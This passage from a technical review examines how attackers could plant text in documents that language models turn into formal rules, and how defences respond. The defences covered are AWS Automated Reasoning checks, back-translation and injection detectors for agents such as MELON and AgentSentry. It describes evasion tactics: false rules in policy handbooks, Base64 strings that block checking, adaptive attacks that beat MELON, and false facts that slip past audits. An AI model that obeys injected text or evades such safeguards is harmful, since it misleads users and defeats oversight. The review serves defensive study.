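The symbol => means "if … then", and each operator comes before the things it applies to. The product then checks an answer in three steps.

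1. An employee tells the chatbot that they are full-time, have worked there for 18 months and want parental leave. The chatbot replies that they are eligible.
2. Language models translate the exchange into premises (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true).
3. An SMT solver, the kind of program that ORSMT used, tests whether the claim follows from the premises and the rules. Here it does, so the verdict is VALID.

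The verdict is INVALID if the claim contradicts the rules and SATISFIABLE if the rules allow the claim to be either true or false. The verdict is IMPOSSIBLE if the premises contradict the rules or the rules conflict with each other. The product only returns the verdict, and the customer's own software determines whether to show the answer.

Small differences in wording can change a rule. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* uses a sentence granting leave after "at least 12 months" as an example of clear writing. The formula for that sentence needs >=. If it used >, the checks could not confirm that someone with exactly 12 months' service is eligible.

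A solver can catch mistakes that language models miss. In an example from An and colleagues, a pensioner has $35.40 to visit a park, and a chatbot says that this is not enough. The usual senior price is $35.75, but paying with discounted credits brings it down to $35.34. The solver found this option, while two Claude models from 2025 agreed with the chatbot.

### Where an attacker's text could enter

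The product extracts twice: once from the document to the rules, and again from each exchange to premises and claims.

The software splits the document into passages, a language model writes variables and rules for each passage, and the software merges variables with similar meanings. The document normally belongs to the customer, so an outsider has fewer opportunities to insert text than with a supplier's quotation. But an employee with editing rights could add a sentence, and a firm may copy text from an insurer or a benefits provider into its handbook. Customers can also merge further documents into an existing policy. For complicated documents, AWS suggests first having another language model rewrite the text as if-then rules, which adds another extraction step.

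Planted text could corrupt a variable's description without changing the rules. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translating answers accurately. Suppose a false sentence in the handbook says that anyone working 20 hours a week counts as full-time, and the model adds this to the description of isFullTime. The leave rule would still look correct, but the checks would treat many part-time staff as full-time.

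The second extraction processes the text that the user and the chatbot write. Customers can deploy a numbered version of the rules that nobody can edit, so nothing a user types can change them. The chatbot's answer may still repeat a claim from a poisoned web page, or contain text meant to mislead the models that translate it.

A user can also get a VALID verdict by lying, without any injection. A part-time employee who claims to be full-time can get one because eligibility does follow from the false premise. AWS gives the similar case of a student who hands in homework late with a fake doctor's note. The answer may pass if no variable records whether a note is genuine, although the result would probably list the fake note as something the models could not translate.

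### What a corrupted rule does to the verdicts

A fictional policy has two rules: full-time staff with more than 12 months' service are eligible for leave, and part-time staff are not. If a part-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether they are eligible, the correct answer is no. These verdicts follow from An and colleagues' definitions.

| What the planted text does | Verdict on "yes" | Verdict on "no" |
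|---|---|---|
| Nothing | INVALID | VALID |
| Removes the part-time rule | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |
| Adds a rule that anyone with more than 12 months' service is eligible | IMPOSSIBLE | IMPOSSIBLE |
| Does both | VALID | INVALID |

An added rule that conflicts with a genuine one is easy to notice, and the product warns customers about conflicting rules when it builds the policy. To get the wrong answer approved here, the attacker has to remove one rule and add another. A single sentence might do both by stating that the part-time exclusion has ended and only length of service now counts. Many policies also specify who qualifies but not who doesn't. If this one had only the full-time rule, adding the false rule would be enough.

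AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes an accidental case of the same fault. A chatbot says that a part-time employee with eight months' service qualifies for leave, and the check returns VALID. The translation is correct, but one rule grants leave to anyone after six months and no rule excludes part-time staff.

A corrupted policy could also make a good chatbot worse. When an answer is INVALID, AWS suggests sending the contradicted rules back to the chatbot so it can write a new answer. In the last row of the table, this would push the chatbot to replace the correct "no" with "yes", which the checks would then approve.

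### Amazon's statement on prompt injection

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists "No prompt injection protection" first among the product's limitations. The checks "validate exactly what you send them", so if the content has been manipulated, they test the manipulated version. AWS tells customers to also use its content filters to detect and block injections.

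According to *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, developers must tag outside material, such as retrieved documents, as user input so that the filter for prompt attacks examines it. AWS compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases, in that AWS supplies a secure service but customers have to protect their own applications.

The filters would probably do little about a poisoned policy document. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filtering prompts and responses, but customers upload policy documents separately. A customer could run the document through the filter first, but the filter that Zhang and colleagues tested often missed false facts.

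AWS also warns that the product may not evaluate any of a submission if part of it is encoded, for example in Base64. An attacker might therefore prevent the check by getting a chatbot to include an encoded string in its reply. An application that shows only VALID answers would withhold the reply, but one that blocks only INVALID answers might let it through.

### Safeguards that bear on a corrupted rule

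By default, three language models translate each exchange separately, and a solver tests whether the translations mean the same thing. If they do not all agree, the product reports an ambiguous translation instead of a verdict. This should stop planted text that misleads only one or two of the models. However, An and colleagues describe this comparison only for exchanges, not for extracting rules from the document. Even if the product compared several extractions, they could all contain the same false rule, as with the false surcharge.

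The product can generate test scenarios that the rules allow and ask a person whether they should be possible. In an example from AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, a full-time employee with three months' service is eligible for leave. A reviewer who knows that the firm requires 12 months would reject this, and the product would then propose a change to the rules. These tests can expose a planted rule because the reviewer's knowledge does not come from the document.

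AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced a different kind of test that November, consisting of questions and answers drawn from the uploaded document. If the document contains a false rule, the expected answers will presumably agree with it, so the corrupted policy will pass. A customer would do better to write some tests before opening the document, as in the purchasing example.

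AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced in February that policies would link back to their source text. The product breaks the document into a numbered list of single statements and shows which ones support each rule and variable. If a policy draws on several documents, the list also shows where each statement came from. A reviewer could then see that a rule about leave came from an insurer's brochure.

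The list could also reveal text that a PDF hides from human readers, since any hidden sentence that supports a rule must be among the extracted statements. AWS advises checking any rule that has no supporting statement. That could catch a rule the model invented or wrote because of a hidden instruction, but not a false rule stated in a planted sentence, because that sentence would be listed as the rule's support.

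The scores that accompany the links could mislead a reviewer, because both are higher when the rules are faithful to the text. One measures how accurately the rules match the document, and a planted rule would probably do well on it. The other measures how much of the document the rules cover, so deleting the planted rule could lower it.

**Human review.** Reviewers can read the rules as formulas or in structured English. Fixed templates produce the English, so a language model can't misstate a rule at this step, as it could in research systems that use one to translate specifications back into natural language.

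An and colleagues tested whether human review improved the rules extracted from Ryanair's refund policy. People spent several hours correcting the rules, for example by restoring exceptions that appeared in another part of the document. On 62 test items, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The reviewers had seen some of the test items while making corrections, and nobody had planted anything in the policy.

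AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a tool that works out what changes would make a customer's failed tests pass. A person has to approve the changes, but AWS treats the source document as the truth and advises reviewers to trust the test results over the list of changed rules. If a revised handbook contains a false rule that no test covers, reviewers can find it only in that list.

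Researchers at AWS are also working on the translation itself. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) proposes certifying that a formula is right in one direction. A formula is sufficient if everything that satisfies it also satisfies the intended rule. "More than 12 months" is sufficient for "at least 12 months", so enforcing it would never grant leave to someone with too little service. The method takes a statement's meaning from its context, and when both are in ordinary language, a language model makes the judgement. False text in the context could therefore change the meaning that the formula has to match.

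### What "up to 99%" measures

In its November 2025 announcement, AWS cited up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". AWS later explained that this figure is the share of correct verdicts when the translation is unambiguous, which excludes cases where the translating models disagree.

The paper's figure of over 99% is for a different measure, which An and colleagues call soundness: the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents, three times each, using rules that nobody had reviewed. Of the 1,689 decisions, 1,131 were about correct answers and 558 were about answers that the checker should not have approved. The last two rows of the table are simple calculations for comparison.

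| Checker | Soundness | Wrong approvals | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 10 | 169 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 27 | 317 |
| Language model as judge, three verdicts must agree | 98.2% | 30 | 366 |
| Approve everything | 67.0% | 558 | 1,131 |
| Approve nothing | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The product therefore approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can score higher on soundness by approving fewer answers. They defend the trade-off because a wrong approval can do real harm in fields such as finance, whereas a chatbot can revise an answer that fails the check. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

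None of these figures comes from a test with a hostile document. The researchers created the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a condition, and treated the documents as the standard of correctness. If a document contained a planted rule, an approval based on that rule would count as a success. The 99% describes how rarely the product approves answers that the document does not support, so it could stay high even if a planted rule led the product to approve answers that the company would reject.

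There seems to be no public report of a poisoned policy document in this product, either from a real incident or from a test. A customer could test this by adding a false sentence to a copy of its handbook, building a policy from the copy and seeing whether the reviewers notice the resulting rule.

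## Translating the specification back and extracting it again

Most users can't read formal notation, but a language model can turn a specification back into English. Researchers have built several checks on this idea. These checks find many accidental errors but are much weaker against planted text, because most compare the specification with the documents the attacker has altered.

### Three checks

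Suppose the hospital asks a language model for a goal in which parcel 1 reaches the ward and stays cold, but the model accidentally writes only (at parcel1 ward). Three checks might find the error:

- Back-translation: a model turns the goal into English, "parcel 1 is in the ward", and a person or another model compares this with the request. The missing condition is easy to see.
- Round trip: a model turns the goal into English and then turns that English into a second goal, and a solver compares the two goals. Both are (at parcel1 ward), so the error passes.
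- Independent re-extraction: a second model writes its own goal from the request, or a model writes one from a different source, and a solver compares the goals. The error shows up if the second goal includes the cold condition.

The round trip ends in a proof about two formulas, but the second formula is based only on an English description of the first. Back-translation compares such a description with the original wording, but a person or a language model has to judge whether they match.

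### The round trip on Texas law

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested the round trip on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas statutes. It has three stages, each a separate call to a language model:

1. The model writes the rule as a logical formula, using a fixed vocabulary for such things as a vehicle's speed at a given time.
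2. The model describes the formula in English without seeing the rule.
3. The model turns that description into a second formula.

An SMT solver then looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are logically equivalent. Suppose the first formula requires headlights at night or in fog, and the second requires them only on foggy nights. The solver could return a clear night with the headlights off, which breaks the first rule but not the second. The fixed vocabulary makes this comparison possible, since a solver treats different names as separate variables even when they refer to the same thing. Every comparison took less than a second.

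If the formulas differ, a language model reads the rule, the description and both formulas, and checks the stages in order. It identifies the first stage that changed the meaning and explains the mistake. Another model call repairs that stage's output, the system repeats the later stages, and the solver compares the formulas again. The system allows three attempts.

The table shows the share of rules for which the two formulas ended up equivalent. "Starting over" means repeating all three stages, up to three times, without a diagnosis.

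| Rules | Model | No repair | Starting over | Repairing the diagnosed stage | Same, with Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at diagnosis. It attributed the fault to the first stage in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses, mostly because it was prompted to examine that stage first. Using Claude for just the diagnosis solved the problem.

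These percentages measure agreement between formulas, not correctness. To test correctness, one of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed the solver's check. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful to the rule, but so were eight of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong. A pass is therefore some evidence that a formula is faithful, but most failures were false alarms. The sample was small and contained no serious errors to detect.

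Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check passes if the first stage drops a condition and the third reproduces the omission. The third stage is likely to do so because it never reads the original rule. The check probably works mainly by finding rules that are hard to translate, such as those with exceptions or nested conditions.

### Describing a specification without reading the request

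*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to translate the specification back into English without seeing the original requirement. A second model, which doesn't see the specification, compares that translation with the requirement. Without this separation, a model that had seen the requirement might read its meaning into the specification and overlook a gap between the two.

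In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the specification removed the last one. The first model described the specification accurately, and the second detected that it removed the wrong element.

The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. In about a third of them, the specification has different wording but the same meaning, so a checker can't score well just by spotting edits. The score is the average of the share of faithful specifications the checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects.

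| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model reads both texts | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |
| claimcheck, with the specification also shown to the second model | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Compared with the single model that had the list, claimcheck caught slightly more of the unfaithful specifications in Dafny but fewer in the other three languages. In Lean, the single model caught 95.9% and claimcheck caught 88.4%, so claimcheck is the worse choice there for anyone mainly worried about missing an attack. When the researchers let the first model read the requirement, the share claimcheck caught fell by a further 6.0 to 8.8 points.

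The two-step method's advantage also shrinks with a better judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4% and 94.8% when it read both texts by itself. With the list, it came within one percentage point of the two-step method in every language, in the version where the judge also sees the specification.

Back-translation is not clearly better than asking a strong model to compare the original statement with its formal version directly. It did worse in an earlier comparison in *Mathesis*, a 2025 paper cited by Amster and colleagues, which used DeepSeek-V3 to check formal statements written by models and labelled by hand. Back-translation had an F1 score of 0.65, while a model shown both versions had 0.85. DeepSeek-V3 is an old model, but the errors in that test were ones that models had made while writing the statements. In claimcheck's benchmark, the researchers created the errors, and most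 of those in Isabelle and Rocq negated the whole statement, which is easy to notice.

### A suspicion score for temporal formulas

SCP-NL2TL, the system from Wang and colleagues that accepts or withholds temporal logic formulas, uses back-translation to score each formula. A judging model compares the back-translation with the instruction and rates the match from 0 to 100 on logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The system divides the average rating by 100 and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score is more suspicious.

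| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | If p, then q at some time within the next 12 to 50 time units | If p, then q must hold throughout the period 3 to 12 time units later |
| Back-translation | At all times, if p holds, q must hold at some time 12 to 50 units later | Between 3 and 12 units from now, q must hold whenever p does |
| Ratings | 95, 92, 100, 95 | 95, 70, 40, 68 |
| Score | 0.045 | 0.318 |

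The rejected formula counts the 3 to 12 units from the present instead of from p, and the low rating for time limits reflects this.

The system then averages this score with a measure of disagreement. It translates the instruction five times, and the disagreement is 1 minus the share of translations in the largest group of equivalent formulas. If four of the five translations were equivalent in the rejected case, the disagreement would be 0.2 and the final score would be (0.318 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.259.

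Repeating the translation is a simple form of re-extraction, much like Amazon's comparison of several translations, but agreement between the results is weak evidence that they are correct. On signal temporal logic, 37.5% of the translations that GPT-5.2 produced consistently were still wrong by the benchmark's standard. Back-translation could distinguish some of these from correct translations, so repetition and back-translation work better together.

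### Back-translating an optimisation model

*Opt-Verifier* compares outlines instead of full texts. One language model call extracts an outline from the problem description, giving the standard problem type, the variant and the constraints. A second call writes the optimisation model, a third turns that model back into an outline, and a fourth compares the two outlines. Further calls describe the solver's answer in English and check it for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it.

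With GPT-4o mini, this process solved 45% of a set of industrial problems, and 29% without the comparison of outlines. It took about nine model calls and a minute per problem.

The evidence that the comparison itself can detect wrong models is weaker. The researchers tested it on 30 correct models and 270 altered ones, and reported a precision of 83% to 92% for the altered models, depending on the problems' difficulty. But 90% of the test models were altered, so a check that flagged every model would have had a precision of 90%.

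*SAC-Opt* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) checks each constraint and the objective separately. A language model lists the parameters, variables, constraints and objective in the problem description, then writes code for each constraint and for the objective. In another call, the model describes each piece of code in English, and a judging model compares that description with the matching item in the list. The system rewrites only the pieces that don't match, for up to five rounds. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on a set of complex linear programmes from 63.8% to 79.6%.

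The comparison doesn't cover the parameters, because their code comes from fixed templates. If the first step records the wrong price, no later step compares that price with anything.

### How to compare two specifications

Comparing the wording of two specifications is an unreliable way to tell whether they mean the same thing. The constraints a ≤ 600 and a ≥ 600 differ by one character but have nearly opposite meanings. The constraints a ≤ 600 and a ≤ 0.6(a + b) look different but are equivalent when the order totals 1,000 tonnes.

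English descriptions have the same problem. *VeriTrans* (Liu, Srivastva and colleagues, 2026) scored back-translations by how many words they shared with the original. Formulas that scored at least 90% were equivalent to the reference 98.3% of the time, but so were 54.1% of those that scored below 70%. Rejecting everything below 75% discarded about a third of the translations, and about 94% of the rest gave the right yes-or-no answer, the same as with no filter. In SAC-Opt's tests, replacing the judging model with a measure of text similarity lowered accuracy on the complex programmes from 79.6% to 65.3%.

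Comparing optimal values can make a wrong model look correct or a correct one look wrong. If the model swaps the two suppliers' prices in the purchasing example, the solver buys 400 tonnes from A and 600 from B. It reports a total of 52 × 400 + 50 × 600 = $50,800, which matches the correct total, although the firm will pay $51,200. A model that minimises 2b, the extra cost of buying from B, has an optimal value of $800 but gives the correct plan. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025), from IBM Research, points out that two correct models can have different optimal values and the same solution. *SOVER* (2026) therefore compares the sets of best solutions.

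For logical formulas, a better test is to check whether each one implies the other. With the two laboratory rules from the RoboGuard section, a solver would find no behaviour that obeys the total ban but breaks the night-time ban. It would, however, find that the visit at noon obeys the night-time ban and breaks the total one. This shows that the formulas are not equivalent and that the night-time ban is looser.

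Optimisation models need an extra step when they use different variables. Suppose a second model of the purchasing problem has one variable, t, for the hundreds of tonnes bought from A:

minimise 52,000 − 200t, subject to 4 ≤ t ≤ 6.

The two models match if a = 100t and b = 1,000 − 100t, because 50 × 100t + 52(1,000 − 100t) = 52,000 − 200t. EquivaMap, a 2025 method described in *ModelEquivBench* (2026), has a language model propose such a mapping and then verifies that the mapping preserves feasibility and optimality.

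*RPX* (2026) gives a precise condition that is the counterpart of implication in both directions. For every plan the first model allows, there must be a way to construct a plan that the second allows and that has an objective value at least as good, and the same must hold from the second model to the first. If both constructions exist, the two models have the same optimal value, and either construction turns a best plan for one into a best plan for the other.

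But the mapping has to respect what the variables mean. In the model with swapped prices, exchanging A and B turns every plan into a plan with the same cost in the correct model, and vice versa. The two models therefore meet the condition, even though the one with swapped prices sends the larger order to the wrong supplier. To prevent this, someone must require that A's tonnes in one model correspond to A's tonnes in the other, because that requirement can't be derived from the algebra.

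### When the source text contains the attacker's sentence

Nobody seems to have tested these checks on planted text, but their design shows what would usually happen. Suppose B's quotation contains the false $3 surcharge and the language model writes 53 as A's price.

The back-translation gives A's price as $53 a tonne. The documents, taken together, support that figure, so an honest judge finds no discrepancy. In the round trip, the English description and the second formula both contain 53, and the solver proves that the two formulas are equivalent. A second model that reads the same documents will probably also write 53. The price is false, but all of these translations are faithful to the text, so better translators would only preserve the error more reliably.

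A check could even undo a correct extraction. If the first model wrote 50 because B has no authority over A's price, a judge comparing the result with the documents might report a missing surcharge, and an automatic repair step would then add it. The solver-based tests have the same flaw because they require a formulation to use every listed number.

The checks are more likely to catch an attack that affects only one step. If a poisoned worked example led the first model to drop the 60% rule, the specification would no longer match the purchasing policy, and a judge that had not read the example could detect the mismatch. The round trip would probably still miss the omission, because the rule would be absent from both formulas.

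The options differ in what they cost and what they miss:

| Check | Cost | Accidental errors it tends to miss | Effect on a planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation, compared with all the documents | Two model calls | Details that the English description leaves out | Passes it |
| Round trip | Three model calls and a solver, plus about 6 to 26 calls per successful repair | Conditions that the first formula left out | Passes it |
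| Second extraction from the same documents | Another extraction and a formal comparison | Mistakes that both models make | Passes it unless the second model rejects the sentence |
| Back-translation, compared with the user's own words | Two model calls, and false alarms about details left to the documents | Errors in those details | Catches it if the result conflicts with something the user said |
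| Back-translation, read by a person | The reader's time | Errors about things the reader doesn't know | Catches it if the reader notices |

### Comparing with the user's own words

An attacker who controls only the documents can't change the user's request, so the request is a better standard. In its request, the hospital named parcel 1 and the ward, and said the parcel had to stay cold. A judge that compared the goals with this request alone could reject all three corrupted goals from the parcel example, even if the paperwork supported every change.

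This works less well for purchasing. The employee asked for the cheapest plan and supplied the firm's policy, which is also trustworthy. A judge given both texts would detect a missing 60% rule. But neither text contains A's price, so the judge could not determine whether 50 or 53 was right. If it flagged every number the employee hadn't mentioned, it would flag both suppliers' prices and capacities in every order.

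Extracting those numbers again from a different source would fill the gap. A model that read only A's quotation would write 50, and a program comparing the two specifications would find the discrepancy. The firm would have to decide in advance which document is authoritative for each number.

Misleading names can make the comparison fail even when the judge reads only trusted text. If an attacker has swapped the names "cold" and "sealed", as in the earlier example, the back-translation of (cold parcel1) is still "parcel 1 is cold", which matches the request.

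### Asking a person

A buyer who reads "A charges $53 a tonne and B charges $52" may remember that A is cheaper and notice the error. People understand such a sentence far more easily than temporal logic, but the description of a plan with several hundred prices is very long. The reader also depends on the model that wrote the description to have done so accurately.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives an example of a back-translation that hides an error. A language model formalised a rule about inserting an item into a list, but its formula failed when the item was null, a special value that means "nothing". The back-translation didn't mention this case, and a judging model that compared it with the original rule clause by clause, in both directions, gave it a perfect score. A human reader would probably have accepted it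 too.

To deal with this, their tool takes two plausible formulas, finds a situation in which they give different results, and asks the user which result is right. In testing, a program that knew the correct formula answered the questions, so the experiments don't show how well people would answer them.

In the purchasing example, the tool could ask whether a plan to buy 800 tonnes from A should be allowed. An employee who knows the 60% rule would answer no without having to read a formula. But if a planted sentence has removed the rule from every candidate specification, the candidates don't differ on this plan, so the tool won't ask about it.

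## Removing untrusted text to see what it changed

Most of the checks in the previous section compare a specification with text that may already contain the attacker's sentence. Another approach is to rerun the model with part of its input removed. If removing a passage changes the model's decision, that passage influenced it. If the model makes the same decision without seeing the user's request, something other than the request probably caused that decision.

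Researchers have built several defences on this idea for agents that use tools, for example to send emails or transfer money. A leave-one-out run removes only one passage, while a masked run replaces the user's request with an unrelated one. Researchers tested all four systems described here on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, office and team-chat tasks. The attacker's text arrives in the outputs of the benchmark's simulated tools.

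### MELON: hiding the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that a hijacked agent's actions no longer depend much on what its user asked for. Before each action, the system runs the model a second time with the same tool outputs, but replaces the user's request with instructions to summarise those outputs and follow any instructions they contain. If the real agent is about to make a tool call similar to one from these second runs, MELON attributes the call to an instruction in the tool outputs and stops the agent.

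The comparison leaves out details that can vary harmlessly. It covers only the recipients of an email, and only the recipient and amount of a payment. MELON also stores calls from earlier masked runs, because the real agent may do some of the user's work before starting on the attacker's.

With GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.1% to 0.2%. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 80.4% to 68.0% and roughly doubled the number of model calls. It raised nine false alarms on 97 harmless tasks. In one of these tasks, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained the amount, the account number and a request for payment. Zhu and colleagues argue that such tasks are real security risks because the agent follows outside instructions without verifying them, but the user wanted the bill paid, and a bill is the normal place to find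 the amount.

They also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. About 73% of these worked through the agent's written reply, which MELON does not compare.

### CausalArmor: leaving out each passage in turn

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures how much each part of the input contributed to an action. It runs only when the agent proposes an action with serious effects, such as sending or deleting something. If Y is the proposed action, C is everything the model has read and X is one part of C, the influence of X is

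Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

P is the probability that the model writes Y. The system divides each result by the length of Y, so long and short actions are comparable. It then flags an untrusted passage S if Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ, where U is the user's request and τ is a safety margin, normally zero.

Suppose an agent would transfer money to a stranger with probability 0.8 after reading everything. Removing only the user's request lowers the probability to 0.7, and removing only a certain web page lowers it to 0.01. The request's influence is log(0.8 ÷ 0.7) = 0.13, and the page's influence is log(0.8 ÷ 0.01) = 4.38. The page has far more influence than the request, so the system flags it.

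Commercial models often don't provide these probabilities, so a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, estimates them. When it flags a passage, another model rewrites the passage to remove instructions but keep facts. The system also deletes the agent's reasoning from after that passage, because it may already include the attacker's aim. The agent then decides again. Without this deletion, the average attack success rate was 1.75% instead of 0.29%.

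Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, in which an attacking model reads an online shop's conversation with a customer and rewrites the product catalogue in response. CausalArmor cut the attacker's success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The attacker apparently did not adapt to the defence, however. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the defence could spread an instruction over several passages, so that no single passage had much influence. They suggest testing groups of passages in future work.

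### AttriGuard: weakening the text

Deleting a passage can also delete facts that the agent needs. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the facts and weakens the language around them. At each step, the agent runs a second time with the same history of actions but with rewritten tool outputs. The rewriting turns structured data into ordinary sentences, and it turns direct commands into reports of what the text states. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one action is necessary for another.

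If the second run proposes the same tool call, AttriGuard lets the real agent make it. If the second run uses the same tool but with different details, a language model judges whether the call still serves the user's request. If the second run doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.

With the defence, none of the standard attacks succeeded on any of the four models tested. Without it, the attacks succeeded an average of 15.5% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. The defence reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 59.8% to 54.4% on that model but raised it from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made tasks take about three times as long.

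He and colleagues then gave an automated attacker a description of each defence, feedback on what it had blocked and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases against AttriGuard and 82.0% against MELON. To beat MELON, it presumably only needed to find text that worked alongside the user's real request but not alongside the neutral one. With 500 attempts, its success rate rose to 90.2% against MELON and stayed at 6.6% against AttriGuard.

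All the successful attacks on AttriGuard made the agent visit a particular website. The attacker could reduce the injected text to a mild hint that the site had more information, so visiting it looked like a reasonable part of the user's task.

The tests excluded tasks in which the user lets a document fully determine whether the assistant takes the action the attacker wants, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list that the attacker can edit. He et al. say their method cannot verify whether such a document is genuine. Extracting values from documents often resembles these excluded tasks, because the user expects the price to come from a quotation.

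### AgentSentry: four versions of the same step

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, combine a masked run with the removal of suspicious text. After each tool output, their system can replay the agent's next step in four versions, without carrying out any of the actions:

| | Tool output as received | Tool output with suspicious passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | What the agent is about to do | Whether it would still do so |
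| A fixed audit question | What the text is trying to make it do | Whether that attempt disappears |

The model answers the audit question by judging whether the tool output contains text meant to direct the agent. If it does, the model quotes those passages and gives the action they call for. The software then deletes the passages to produce the cleaned output.

The main rule raises an alarm if the action the agent was about to take and the action the text called for both disappear after cleaning. Other rules check for a gradual shift over three tool outputs and for an action that an earlier text called for. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned output instead of stopping.

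In one case, the user wanted to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained instructions to read the user's unread email and forward it to the attacker. The agent's first two steps, looking up a contact and creating the event, were the same with the cleaned calendar. The third step, reading the email, appeared only with the original calendar, so AgentSentry stopped it, and the agent finished scheduling the lunch.

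With the defence, none of 949 attacks succeeded on any of the three models tested, compared with averages of 26% to 39% without it. The defence raised between two and five false alarms on 97 harmless tasks, depending on the model. It was weaker when the attacker's text took effect many steps later or was spread over several sources. In a separate test of such cases, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues also designed 36 attacks against particular parts of AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two got past the defence. Both stated a false recipient as an ordinary fact and gave no instruction, so the audit found nothing to remove. B's false surcharge in the purchasing example is the same kind of text.

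### Comparing the four systems

The developers' own AgentDojo results are not directly comparable, because they used different models and attacks:

| System | Model | Attack success, before and after | Harmless tasks completed, before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | GPT-4o | 16.1%, 0.2% | 80.4%, 68.0% | About 2 times the model calls |
| CausalArmor | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5%, 0.1% | 92.8%, 86.6% | 1.2 times as long |
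| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5%, 0% | 59.8%, 54.4% | 2.9 times as long, measured under attack |
| AgentSentry | Qwen3-Max | 33.2%, 0% | 85.6%, 80.4% | 2.2 times as long |

Zhang and colleagues ran all four on the same three models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. The ranges below cover the three models.

| System | Average attack success | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 1.0% to 1.9% | 14% to 24% |
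| CausalArmor | 12.0% to 13.0% | 45% to 66% |
| AttriGuard | 1.5% to 7.3% | 21% to 26% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 2% to 5% |

CausalArmor and AttriGuard did much worse here than in their own developers' tests. The different models and a newer version of the benchmark may explain some of this, and developers also tend to tune their own system more carefully than its rivals. MELON had a low attack rate, but it stops the agent whenever it detects an attack, so its agents completed the user's task only 28% to 41% of the time under attack.

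### From tool calls to specifications

None of the four systems would handle the surcharge sentence well without changes. A version of MELON adapted for extraction would find the same prices with or without the user's request, so it would treat every price as an attack. CausalArmor would do much the same, because a quotation influences a price far more than a request that mentions no prices. AttriGuard's rewriting would preserve the false surcharge as a fact, so the number 53 would appear in both runs and pass. AgentSentry would probably pass it too, just as it passed the false recipients.

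A version for specifications would have to examine each field separately. The following procedure is an untested proposal, and its figures are calculated from the fictional purchasing example or from assumed error rates.

1. Before anyone opens the documents, the firm lists which sources may set each field, as AuthGuard-R does for a robot's mission.
2. The language model extracts a specification from the request and all the documents, using fixed names for the variables so that the fields line up between runs.
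3. It repeats the extraction several times, leaving out a different document each time.
4. A program compares each new specification with the full one, field by field: the objective, each constraint and each number.
5. The program lists which document moved which field and reports any document that moved a field it may not set.

Suppose the employee's request gives the 1,000 tonnes, and the documents are the two quotations and the purchasing policy. If the model accepts B's false surcharge, the runs should give these results:

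| Field | All documents | Without A's quotation | Without B's quotation | Without the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A's price | 53 | Missing | 50 | 53 |
| A's capacity | 800 | Missing | 800 | 800 |
| B's price | 52 | 52 | Missing | 52 |
| B's capacity | 800 | 800 | Missing | 800 |
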